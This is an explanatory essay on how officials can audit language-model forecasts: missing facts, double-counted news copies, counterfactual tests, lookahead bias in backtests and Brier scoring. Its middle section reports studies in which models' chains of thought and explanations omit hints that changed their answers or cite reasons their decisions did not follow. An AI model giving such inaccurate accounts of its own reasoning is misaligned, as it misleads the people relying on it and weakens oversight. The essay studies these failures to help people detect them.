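Some facts that matter to a decision are never written down. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians add together things that differ in ways that may matter for a particular decision. Hayek was arguing against central planning, and concluded that the "man on the spot" should make decisions but would still need some information about the wider economy.

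Language models weaken the argument a little, since they can read letters and call notes that would never fit into a statistical table. But they can read only what someone has written down. If a plant manager hears that the factory's largest customer is leaving and tells no one but a deputy, the ministry will have to phone to find out.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a decisive fact outside a formula in the 1950s. From a professor's age, subject and personality, a formula puts the chance of a trip to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with 90%, yet there is nothing wrong with how the formula was built. Broken legs are so rare that none occurred in the cases behind it. An official can type the broken leg into a language model's prompt, which is a real advantage over a formula,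 but only if the official knows about it. (People also see broken legs where there are none, which bears on when they should override a model.)

A model's search may miss a relevant fact that is available in writing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast events from news articles. Depending on the set of questions, the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Part of the gap is probably because events that newspapers anticipate are easier to forecast. Still, a reply gives little sign of what the search missed, so officials should keep the search terms and the list of results.

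A fact can also be in the file and have no effect on the answer. The model may even mention the fact and still give the same number it would have given without it. Reading the reply won't reveal this, but changing the fact in the file and seeing whether the number changes can.

Factors that are hard to measure tend to get a weight of zero. The ministry's calculation includes a loss of 100 million and a payment of 20 million, but leaves out the hardship of being out of work and the precedent that a payment would set. Officials can ask how large either factor would have to be to reverse the decision, without estimating its actual size. If the forecast probability of the loss is 30%, the payment avoids an average loss of 30 million for 20 million, so the precedent would have to cost more than 10 million. If the forecast were 15%, the calculation would favour withholding the payment, unless the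 hardship, if it occurred, was worth more than about 33 million. People who can't agree on what a harm is worth can often agree on whether it is above or below such a figure.

### Stated reasons as evidence

If asked which factors it considered, a model can give sensible reasons that had no effect on its forecast. It produces its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, one likely token at a time, and sensible reasons are a likely answer even when the forecast didn't depend on them.

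Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three questions about it: whether the reasoning determines the answer, whether it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and whether the model used it at all. An official who wants to know what influenced a forecast needs the reasoning to be complete, but even a long, careful chain of thought may leave out something that influenced it.

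Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a user's stated opinion or a visual pattern in the options. Over 41,832 runs, Young counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion. Earlier research had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are rough, because researchers have to decide what counts as an acknowledgement, and three ways of deciding gave results up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases.

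Officials often see only the final reply, which can leave out what the reasoning contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases the reasoning showed signs of the hint but the visible reply did not. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best model in Young's ranking, the figure was 92.5%.

Sarfati and colleagues ran a test closer to the ministry's problem than planted hints, which are artificial. For 354 forecasting questions, they removed one real news article at a time (1,303 removals) and compared the average forecast over three runs with and without the article. The forecast moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between two runs on the same file. Averages over three runs still vary by chance, so some of those 107 movements may be unrelated to the missing article.

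The researchers also added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model followed the article and cited it openly in 81.2% of cases, and followed it silently in only 2.5%. It was usually open about its source, but the article still misled it in 83.7% of cases overall.

A test on a larger version of the model suggests why the written reasoning can be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. When the researchers made the model answer without a chain of thought, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the main test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For most questions, the model seems to have had its answer before it wrote any reasons.

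Stated reasons still contain some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted each model's verdict on a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The gain from the explanation is

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

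If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. Yet it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

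In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at naming changes to a case that would change their own decision. However, a prompt that guided models with rationales made their explanations more like human ones but less accurate about the decision. The reasons a model gives are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test.

### When more news made forecasts worse

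Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that giving a model more documents, to avoid missing something, can make its forecasts less accurate. They used 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, taken from forecasting platforms, and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, their program searched only the articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the search terms, rated the 20 closest articles for relevance and summarised up to ten of them. It then made five forecasts, and the program took the middle one.

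The table gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The cautious version of Qwen kept at most five articles, and its instructions stressed that such events are rare. Hermes is another small model.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.159 | 33% |
| Qwen, with news | 0.250 | 49% |
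| Qwen, with news, cautious version | 0.184 | 39% |
| Hermes, no news | 0.192 | 42% |
| Hermes, with news | 0.226 | 48% |
| 15% for every question | 0.127 | 15% |

Only 15% of the events happened. Qwen's forecasts were already too high without news, and news pushed them higher. The average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five. The news did contain useful information. Given a random pair of one event that happened and one that didn't, Qwen gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72.2% of the time with news and 70.7% without. But this small improvement in ranking did not make up for forecasts that were too high almost everywhere.

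Balanced coverage did not help either. When Lu and Zhang added five articles that gave equal weight to both sides, Qwen's score worsened from 0.250 to 0.272, and the cautious version's from 0.184 to 0.227. (Fabricated articles that took a side moved the forecasts further, whichever publisher they named.)

Lu and Zhang never compared several copies of one report with the same number of independent reports, so they didn't directly test the title's suggestion that the models mistook repetition for confirmation. One of their results suggests that repetition is the smaller part of the problem. Qwen made a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no article, and the program took the middle forecast. The score was 0.222, which undid about 30% of the damage from the news. The other 70% can't come from combining articles, because no forecast drew on more than one. A likelier cause is that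 the model treats coverage of a possibility as a sign that it will happen. Both models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be less prone to this.

### Copies counted as confirmation

Counting copies as separate evidence can reverse a decision. Suppose the ministry starts with a 10% probability that unemployment will pass 6%. It then reads a warning from a source that warns in 65% of the cases where unemployment later passes 6% and in 35% of the cases where it doesn't. One warning multiplies the odds by 65/35, or 1.86, and raises the probability to 17%. Three independent warnings would raise it to 42%. If the three are reprints of one agency story, the probability should still be 17%, and a model that counts them separately will lead the ministry to pay when it shouldn't.

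Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out many originals and their program missed every copy that a model had reworded.

They then showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had almost no evidence beyond the reports. When the models saw three identical reprints under different outlets' names instead of one report, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 64% to 76%, which may be chance, and fell to zero when the prompt stated that all the reports were reprints of one agency story. The same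 note made no significant difference to the small models. When the three reports were worded differently, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim, and it still accepted 36% after a note that they were rewrites of one story.

A model can also recognise a shared source and still count it twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 papers about medical trials. When they asked which of two papers came from a separate trial, the model was right ten times out of ten on each of three medical claims. But when they asked it in a fresh conversation to weigh the evidence, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent support five times out of five on each claim. Telling the model to group the papers by trial removed the error on two further claims. The study covered only five claims, but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's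 assurance that it can identify which reports overlap.

The strongest recent models account for overlap between reports almost perfectly when the prompt describes it in numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, generated 2,976 artificial cases with two sources, three reports from each and an exact right answer. When the prompt gave the reliability of the reports and how strongly they depended on one another, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed the exact answer only three times between them. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, they matched the exact answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases respectively, though they couldn't have matched it every time without the missing numbers. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted even with the numbers, giving three fully dependent reports the weight of about 2.9 independent ones.

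Telling a model to count each source once is a common remedy, but it made the two strongest models worse whenever the reports were not exact copies. If two journalists question the same official separately, the second report adds some information. In Shao and colleagues' set-up, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent ones when the correlation between them is 0.3. For the ministry, that would give a probability of 24%, above its threshold, while counting the source once gives 17%. Officials should therefore include every report and tell the model what they know about where each came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that answers from several AI systems can overlap in the same way if the systems search the same collection of documents.

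### Testing factors one at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a factor affected an answer is to change that factor and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this for unexpected behaviour in language models in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the same error in one of 30. An investigation took 5 to 15 such edits and cost about one or two dollars. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped predict what an edit would do.

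An institution can apply the same method to a forecast or an assessment.

1. Before anyone sees the model's answer, ask two or three people who know the subject to list the factors separately, with the direction and rough size of each effect. People who have already read the answer will probably list the factors that it mentions.
2. Run the unchanged question about 30 times and record the average and the spread. Turn off web search, or the model may find the documents that later steps remove.
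3. Remove one factor at a time, from every document that mentions it, and run the question again.
4. Reverse one factor at a time, for example by turning a closure into an expansion.
5. Add an article that the same people have agreed is irrelevant.
6. Search for what is missing from the file.

The list should also include the factors given as decisive in the model's explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes changing those factors and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

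The second step repeats runs for the same reason as the tests of wording, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations can also vary between identical runs. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded edits that changed several things at once. If the only document about a factory closure also contains the latest unemployment figure, removing it tests the effect of both together.

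### The ministry's results

The finance ministry first tries a quick version, running each test once. The forecast is 30%. It stays at 30% when officials remove a notice that a factory will close, and rises to 38% when they add an article about a museum in another country.

The unchanged 30% shows only that removing this one document made no visible difference in one run. The model may have overlooked the notice, or a newspaper article elsewhere in the file may report the same closure. Variation between runs could also have hidden a real drop of a few points. Or the effect may have been rightly small, if the factory employs only forty people.

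The list that people drew up beforehand helps to separate these explanations. Suppose it notes that the factory employs 0.5% of the region's labour force. Unemployment is 5.4%, so the closure could take it to 5.9%, just below the 6% in the question. A good forecast should respond to the closure. The officials run the question 30 times with every mention of the closure removed, and another 30 times with the closure replaced by an expansion. If the average stays near 30% throughout, the model is almost certainly not using the closure, even if it lists the closure first among its reasons. If the average falls to 22% only when every mention is gone, the model was using the closure all along, and the notice repeated what another document contained.

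A single run can't establish the rise to 38%, though it looks worse. When Lu and Zhang ran the same forecaster twice on unchanged questions, the forecasts differed by 6 points on average. Suppose the ministry's runs have a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points, so a gap of 8 could easily be chance. The difference between two averages of 30 runs has a standard deviation of 6 × √(2/30), or about 1.5 points, so a gap of 8 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

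If the rise persists, the officials can try other irrelevant articles. A rise with every article would suggest that the length of the file affects the forecast, while a rise with only gloomy ones would suggest that tone does. The museum article hasn't changed this quarter's decision, because 30% and 38% are both above the threshold. But in a quarter when the forecast was 15%, the same 8-point rise would push it over the threshold and release 20 million.

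None of these tests can find a factor that is missing from the file, so the officials also have to ask people. Specific questions work better than general ones. People can easily answer "Is there anything we should know?" with a polite no, whereas "What would you have to learn to put this below 20%?" makes the regional office think about facts that could change the decision. Suppose someone there replies that a logistics company has just signed a lease and plans to hire 900 people. The officials confirm the lease, add it to the file and run the question 30 times. If the average falls to 26%, they can record the fact and go ahead with the payment, but if it falls to 17%, the new fact is enough to change the decision.

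## Testing forecasts on past data without letting the model remember the answer

Removing and reversing factors shows the finance ministry what moves its model's 30% forecast, but not whether 30% is a good figure. Judging that requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, and a live record builds slowly because each of the ministry's forecasts takes a year to resolve. A backtest is a tempting shortcut. It tests a forecasting method on past events whose outcomes are already known. Officials would give the model the figures for spring 2019, ask for the probability that unemployment would exceed 6% within a year, and repeat this for forty other quarters.

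Economists have long tested statistical models on past data. They estimate a model on data up to 2019, forecast 2020, then add the 2020 data and forecast the next year, so each forecast uses only earlier data. They can't restrict a finished language model in this way, because its developer trained it on text up to the training cutoff, which may include articles about unemployment in 2020. If those articles improve the model's "forecast" for 2020, the backtest suffers from lookahead bias, which is apparent forecasting skill that comes from information dated after the forecast.

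### The condition a backtest has to meet

Split the outcome, *Y*, into two parts. Let *m* be the best expectation anyone could have formed from what was public on the forecast date, and let *u* be the surprise, *Y* − *m*. If *f* is the model's forecast and E means the average, then

E[(*Y* − *f*)²] = E[*u*²] + E[(*f* − *m*)²] − 2 Cov(*f*, *u*)

E[*u*²] is the error that no forecaster could avoid, and E[(*f* − *m*)²] is the error from the model's own misjudgement. The covariance, Cov(*f*, *u*), measures whether the forecast *f* tends to be high when the surprise *u* is high. In a real forecast it is zero on average, because nothing known at the time can predict the surprise. A backtest is therefore valid only if the forecast is uncorrelated with the part of the outcome that could not have been known. The formula also works for a yes-or-no event, where *Y* is 1 or 0 and the left-hand side is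 the Brier score.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score on past data. Suppose all public information pointed to unemployment of 5.6%, and the actual figure was equally likely to be 5.0% or 6.2%. A forecast of 5.6% has an average squared error of 0.36. A model that moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards the remembered outcome has an error of 0.20, which is 44% lower. It would not have this advantage when forecasting next year's unemployment, because there is no outcome to remember.

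Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, ask what a researcher must know about a model's training text before drawing any conclusion from its average error in a sample. They think economists can manage this problem by choosing the model and the research design carefully. A ministry that rents a commercial model is less able to do this because it may know little about the training text beyond a stated cutoff.

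Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu argued in 2025 that accuracy can't distinguish memory from skill for periods before a model's training cutoff, because either could produce the same correct forecast. They asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) reports that the model often reproduced these values almost exactly, and that neither hiding identifying details nor telling it to respect a historical boundary prevented this. Because the argument applies to any test that looks only at accuracy, researchers who want to find lookahead bias have to vary some condition of the test, such as the date in the prompt or the date at which the training text ends.

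### Telling a model to ignore what came later

Many backtests rely on telling the model not to use anything it learned about later events. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which such instructions still left a 52% gap between pretending not to know about later events and actually not knowing.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell from a reply whether a model remembered the answer. One prompt tells the model to ignore everything after May 15, 2002, apart from a few supplied figures. It then gives today's date as May 15, 2005, along with the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), economic growth and inflation, and asks for the rate a year later. Kimi-K2 Instruct, an open Chinese model, reasoned from the Fed's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast 5.0%. The actual rate on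 May 15, 2006 was 5.00% (Federal Reserve, *Open Market Operations*). The model's explanation mentions nothing after 2002 except the supplied figures, so a reader can't tell whether it reasoned well, got lucky or remembered the rate.

One test is to run the same prompt many times, then repeat the runs with today's date moved far beyond the model's release. The economic figures and the instruction to ignore everything after 2002 stay the same. If the model followed that instruction, both sets of forecasts should have the same distribution. If they differ, the real date is probably leading the model to use knowledge it was told to ignore.

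A second version moves the limit from 2002 to the actual forecast date, May 2005, so the model may use everything up to then. This checks for a less obvious problem, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model's training text contains detailed background on the periods it covers, including speeches, policy details and people's worries at the time. A forecaster in 2005 could legitimately have used that background, but the model won't have the equivalent for next year unless someone supplies it. A backtest can therefore overstate how well a model will forecast, even if no outcomes leak.

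None of the models Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed either version of the test. A failure doesn't show how much of a model's accuracy comes from memory, because the test compares forecasts with one another and not with outcomes. A model might also fail because it reacts oddly to a date in the distant future. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a pass would not guarantee that a backtest is unaffected by memory. But the test is inexpensive to run and needs no access to the model's internals, and the failures are a good reason to distrust any backtest whose only safeguard is an instruction not to use later information.

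### Asking for the outcome and supplying only a date

Gao and colleagues tested for memory more directly, by asking for the outcome without giving the model anything to forecast from. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock-market ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall by adding the probabilities of "up" and "down". The sum is close to 1 when the model chooses either direction and close to 0 when it answers "unknown".

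In July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99% when given only the company's name, its ticker and the date. A backtest that showed this model the original headline and asked whether it was good news would count the answer as a successful forecast, even though the model could have answered from memory.

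The model's average recall was well above zero for the years before its December 2023 cutoff and fell almost to zero in the year after. Gao and colleagues then checked whether the model's forecasts were more accurate where recall was stronger. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in the model's rating of a headline was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This link was about a third stronger where recall was one standard deviation higher. When the model forecast company investment from earnings calls, the same difference in recall was associated with a link between forecast and actual investment that was about 12% stronger. In both cases, the extra accuracy was no longer statistically significant after the cutoff, as expected if memory was the cause.

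The recall measure reflects a model's commitment to an answer even when the answer is wrong, so a model that guesses confidently would appear to remember. The measure's sharp drop after the training cutoff is good evidence that Llama-3.3-70B was mostly not guessing in this way, but an institution testing another model should check for the same drop before trusting the measure. Calculating the measure also requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't supply.

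### Models that cannot know the outcome

The cleanest comparison is with a model whose training text stops before the event. Researchers have built several families of these models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT, which has one for every year from 2013 to 2024. Training a new model for every year is expensive, so these models are small, with about 1.5 billion and 1.3 billion parameters respectively. A leading model will therefore usually beat them for reasons unrelated to memory.

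Arunkumar and colleagues used both families to study how language models read the Federal Reserve. They collected 429 policy statements and sets of minutes that its rate-setting committee released between February 2000 and January 2026. Before using these documents, they ran a test like Gao and colleagues' on the economy as a whole. For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they asked whether the first published figure for US economic growth was above or below an annual rate of 2%.

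The score is the probability that a model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen strong-growth quarter than for a randomly chosen weak-growth one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Could its training text contain the outcomes? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, using the version from before each outcome | No | 0.48 |
| Simple rule based on earlier growth | No | 0.45 |
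| ChronoGPT, 2011 version | Only for the first 47 quarters | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | Yes, for 99 quarters | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes, for most quarters | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes, for most quarters | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes, for most quarters | 0.83 |

The 2011 version of ChronoGPT scored about 0.6 even on the 53 quarters after its training data ends. A model can beat a coin toss without any memory of the outcome if it tends to answer "above" for some kinds of date and growth happened to be strong on those dates. An auditor who compared a suspect model with 0.5 would then mistake this pattern for memory. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compare each modern model, on the same questions, with versions of ChronoGPT trained only on earlier text. Six of the seven modern models still scored higher after a correction for making seven comparisons, so those six do seem to have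 memorised which years had strong growth.

Most of the study's other results were negative. The modern models scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, which could also have seen the outcomes, but none of those gaps was statistically significant after the correction, so it is unclear whether larger models remember more than small ones. The study also tested whether models remember individual quarters by comparing quarters within the same year, but this was inconclusive because few years had both strong and weak growth.

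The researchers also checked whether each fixed version of a date-limited model did better on outcomes from before its cutoff than on later ones. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and all were compatible with zero. Asking whether the Fed raised or lowered its rate on a given date did not work as a test of memory, because versions of DatedGPT that could not know the answer still scored 0.79. The reason for that score is unknown.

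A popular test of whether a document was in a model's training data also failed. It averages the probabilities that the model gives to the document's least likely words, on the theory that fewer words get very low probabilities in a text seen in training. OLMo-2's training collection is searchable, so Arunkumar and colleagues could check it directly. They found passages from 68% of the eligible documents released up to 2021, and none from 2023 onwards. The latest match was a statement from November 2, 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Among documents of the same type from the same year, the test scored only 0.54 at telling those in the collection from those missing. Its apparent successes elsewhere came from differences in the documents' era and type.

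Finally, they measured how much a language model's memory of outcomes improves a forecast. They built a nowcast of US growth, which is an estimate for the current or just-ended period made before the official release, from eleven monthly indicators and a language model's reading of the latest Fed document. They scored 150 nowcasts covering 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024. Switching from a date-limited model to one that could have seen the outcomes had effects ranging from a 0.9% increase in the typical error to a 3.4% reduction. Leaving out 2020 or 2021 changed the sign of some results.

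The smallest improvement that the test could reliably detect was between 8.8% and 13.1%, so the result does not rule out lookahead bias in the models. The precision of such a test improves with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting a 3.4% advantage would take at least 6.7 times as many quarters (8.8/3.4, squared), or more than 80 years of data. Gao and colleagues could find an effect because stock markets provide thousands of outcomes, while an economy has only four quarters a year.

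The nowcast was also a weak base for the test because it predicted growth no better than a running average of past growth. It was much better at predicting inflation, but no model's reading of the Fed's documents improved it. The readings also did not correct the errors of three established nowcasts, including those of the New York and Atlanta Feds. These results give little support to the hope that language models can extract hidden signals from central-bank documents, though the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters.

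### Auditing the simulated Federal Reserve committee

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the Fed's rate-setting committee with twelve copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each copy receives the biography and outlook of a real member, along with economic data as they stood at the time. The simulated members discuss the economy, state the rates they favour and vote on the chair's proposal. In a backtest covering 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, the simulated rate was off by an average of 8.3 basis points (0.083 percentage points), and the simulation correctly identified a rise, a cut or no change 91% of the time.

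The simulation starts each meeting from the true current rate. The Fed changed its rate at only 74 of the 218 meetings, so a rule that always predicts "no change" does quite well, with an average error of 12.6 basis points. In a March 2026 presentation of an earlier version, Kazinnik and Sinclair also let the simulation continue from its own previous decisions, so its errors accumulated. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026), a response by an ECB economist, describes the simulation's accuracy in that exercise as "much lower".

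GPT-4o's training cutoff is October 2023, which leaves 196 meetings before it and 22 after. The simulation's average error was 8.2 basis points before the cutoff and 9.1 after. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude from this similarity that memory does not explain the results. But the two periods were not equally hard to forecast. The Fed's own list of rate changes shows six cuts totalling 175 basis points in the 22 later meetings, so forecasting no change at every meeting would have given an average error of 8.0 basis points (175/22).

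| | Meetings | Simulation's average error | "No change" average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 196 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| After the cutoff | 22 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| All | 218 | 8.3 | 12.6 |

The simulation beat the simple rule of always predicting "no change" by 37% at meetings whose outcomes could have been in its training data, but did worse than the rule at meetings after the training cutoff. Lookahead bias would produce this pattern, though 22 meetings are too few to prove it. After the cutoff, the simulation's errors totalled 25 basis points more than the rule's, the size of one ordinary rate change. It did slightly better than the rule on direction, which it predicted correctly at 18 of the 23 meetings from September 2023 onwards, compared with 17 for "no change".

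The reported similarity between forecast errors before and after the training cutoff is also weak evidence that the model wasn't remembering outcomes. The published test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 basis points either way, so memory could have cut the earlier errors by a third or more without producing a detectable difference.

Market prices are a tougher benchmark. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) examined forecasts of the Fed's rate since 2022. On the day of the meeting, futures contracts were off by about 1 basis point on average. The outcome priced as most likely on Kalshi, a regulated exchange where people bet on events, happened every time. The simulation was off by 22.6 basis points on average during the rate rises of 2022 and 2023. In September 2024 it was off by 45.5 basis points because it predicted a small cut, while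 Kalshi's traders leaned towards the half-point cut that the Fed made. Traders on the day have later information than the simulation receives, so the gap overstates the difference in skill. Still, anyone who wants to forecast the Fed's next move can look up these prices.

Kazinnik and Sinclair offer further evidence on whether the simulation relied on memory. When they asked GPT-4o for each decision without giving it any economic data, it stated the correct rate change for 97.2% of meetings. Yet nine of the simulation's ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall, including the emergency cut of March 2020. If the simulation were simply recalling outcomes, it should have predicted these correctly.

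This is a good argument that the model didn't simply copy the outcomes, but it doesn't rule out that memory partly influenced its predictions. The simulation usually got the direction of large moves right but underestimated their size, which partial influence could explain. Suppose the data alone pointed to a rise of 35 basis points when the Fed raised rates by 75. A model that moved 40% of the way towards the remembered outcome would predict 51, close to the half-point steps the simulation produced in 2022. A cautious forecaster with no memory of the outcome could also produce this pattern.

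If the 97.2% figure covers all 218 meetings, it amounts to 212 correct answers. Only 196 meetings took place before the cutoff, so at least 16 of those answers would concern meetings that the model supposedly couldn't know about. The cutoff may be less sharp than stated. But the Fed also left rates unchanged at exactly 16 of the 22 later meetings, so a model that remembered every earlier decision and answered "no change" for the rest would also get 212 right. Arunkumar and colleagues found the same problem with their own questions, which a model could sometimes answer correctly without memory.

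Researchers who revise a method after seeing its results can also fit it to history, even if the model has memorized none of it. The March version of the simulation got the direction right 77.2% of the time and the July version 90.8%. On April 10, 2026, before the latest revision, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded the simulation's forecasts for the next two meetings. It predicted a rate cut in April and a rise in June, and the Fed did neither. The revised version gets both meetings right, but Kazinnik and Sinclair count those results as retrospective.

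Their remedy is the right one. From July 2026 they store each forecast in a dated public record five to seven days before the meeting, next to the prices on two prediction markets. The Fed held its rate in July and raised it by a quarter point in September, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so September is the first meeting in this record at which "no change" is wrong. Kazinnik and Sinclair mainly want a laboratory for questions such as how political pressure affects a committee, and they also report that the simulated discussion adds no accuracy. (Even a perfect prediction of the Fed's decision would not show that the decision was wise.)

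### What a backtest is still good for

Lookahead bias usually makes a model look more accurate than it is, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. If the ministry's model can't beat a simple rule on past quarters whose outcomes may be in its training data, it is unlikely to do better on next year's. But prior knowledge can sometimes make a model's results worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite research in which removing company names from headlines improved a model's stock picks, apparently because its knowledge of the companies had interfered with its predictions.

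A backtest is also an easy way to find faults before forecasting begins. It can reveal that a program reads the wrong column, that the model sometimes returns 30 instead of 0.30, or that forecasts vary widely between identical runs. However, it is a poor way to choose between prompts, because the prompt with the best score on past quarters may just be the one that leads the model to recall the most outcomes from its training data.

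An institution that reports accuracy from a backtest should give the model data as first published. Statistical offices revise their figures, sometimes for years. Suppose the ministry's region first reported unemployment of 5.4% for a quarter and later corrected it to 5.8%. A model given 5.8% in a backtest has information that no official had at the time. Archives such as the Philadelphia Fed's real-time data set keep each figure as it stood on a given date. The ministry should also decide beforehand whether to score forecasts against the first or the revised outcome. But supplying the right figures won't remove what the model learned in training. Eliseev and Seleznev cite research in which models asked for past US growth returned a mixture of early and revised figures.

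Search results can also reveal the answer to the model. A search engine limited to pages from before June 2019 may still return a page that someone has since updated, or rank a warning first that was obscure at the time but became famous after later events. It is safer to search a stored collection that nobody has changed since the forecast date, as Lu and Zhang did. Officials should keep the search results with each forecast so that a reviewer can check them for information from after that date.

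Evaluators should also report results separately for the periods before and after the model's training cutoff, and score the same simple forecasting rule on both, because one period may be easier to forecast than the other. The model's release date is a safer dividing line than its stated cutoff, which can be vague or wrong. Both the forecast date and the outcome have to fall after that line. If a model's training text runs to June 2023, for example, its forecast for the end of 2023 "as of January" can draw on months of information that nobody had in January. The report should also state the smallest difference that the later sample could have detected, because a short test can miss a real difference.

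If the ministry's model came out 18 months ago and each quarterly forecast takes a year to resolve, only two or three forecasts for the region have resolved with answers the model could not have remembered. Forecasts for other regions would add some evidence, but less than their number suggests, because a national downturn affects all regions at once. By the time the sample is large enough, the ministry will probably have replaced the model. Forecasts over shorter periods resolve sooner, which is one advantage of scoring nowcasts live, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does.

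## Scoring live forecasts against experts and markets

A model can't remember the outcomes of live forecasts, as it can in backtests. But an average score of 0.17 can be impressive on one set of questions and worse than a fixed guess on another, so the finance ministry also needs a score to compare it with. That score can come from the base rate (how often such events happen), a group of experts or a market price. Researchers published comparisons with all three in 2026.

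### The Brier score and its three parts

A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A model that gives an 80% probability to unemployment passing 6% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if that happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If the real chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is

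*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging never improves the expected score. Being off by 10 percentage points on every question adds 0.01 to that score, and being off by 20 points adds 0.04.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

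Calibration error and resolution are calculated by grouping forecasts that share a stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, *b*, which is the share of events that happened across all questions. It is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the questions.

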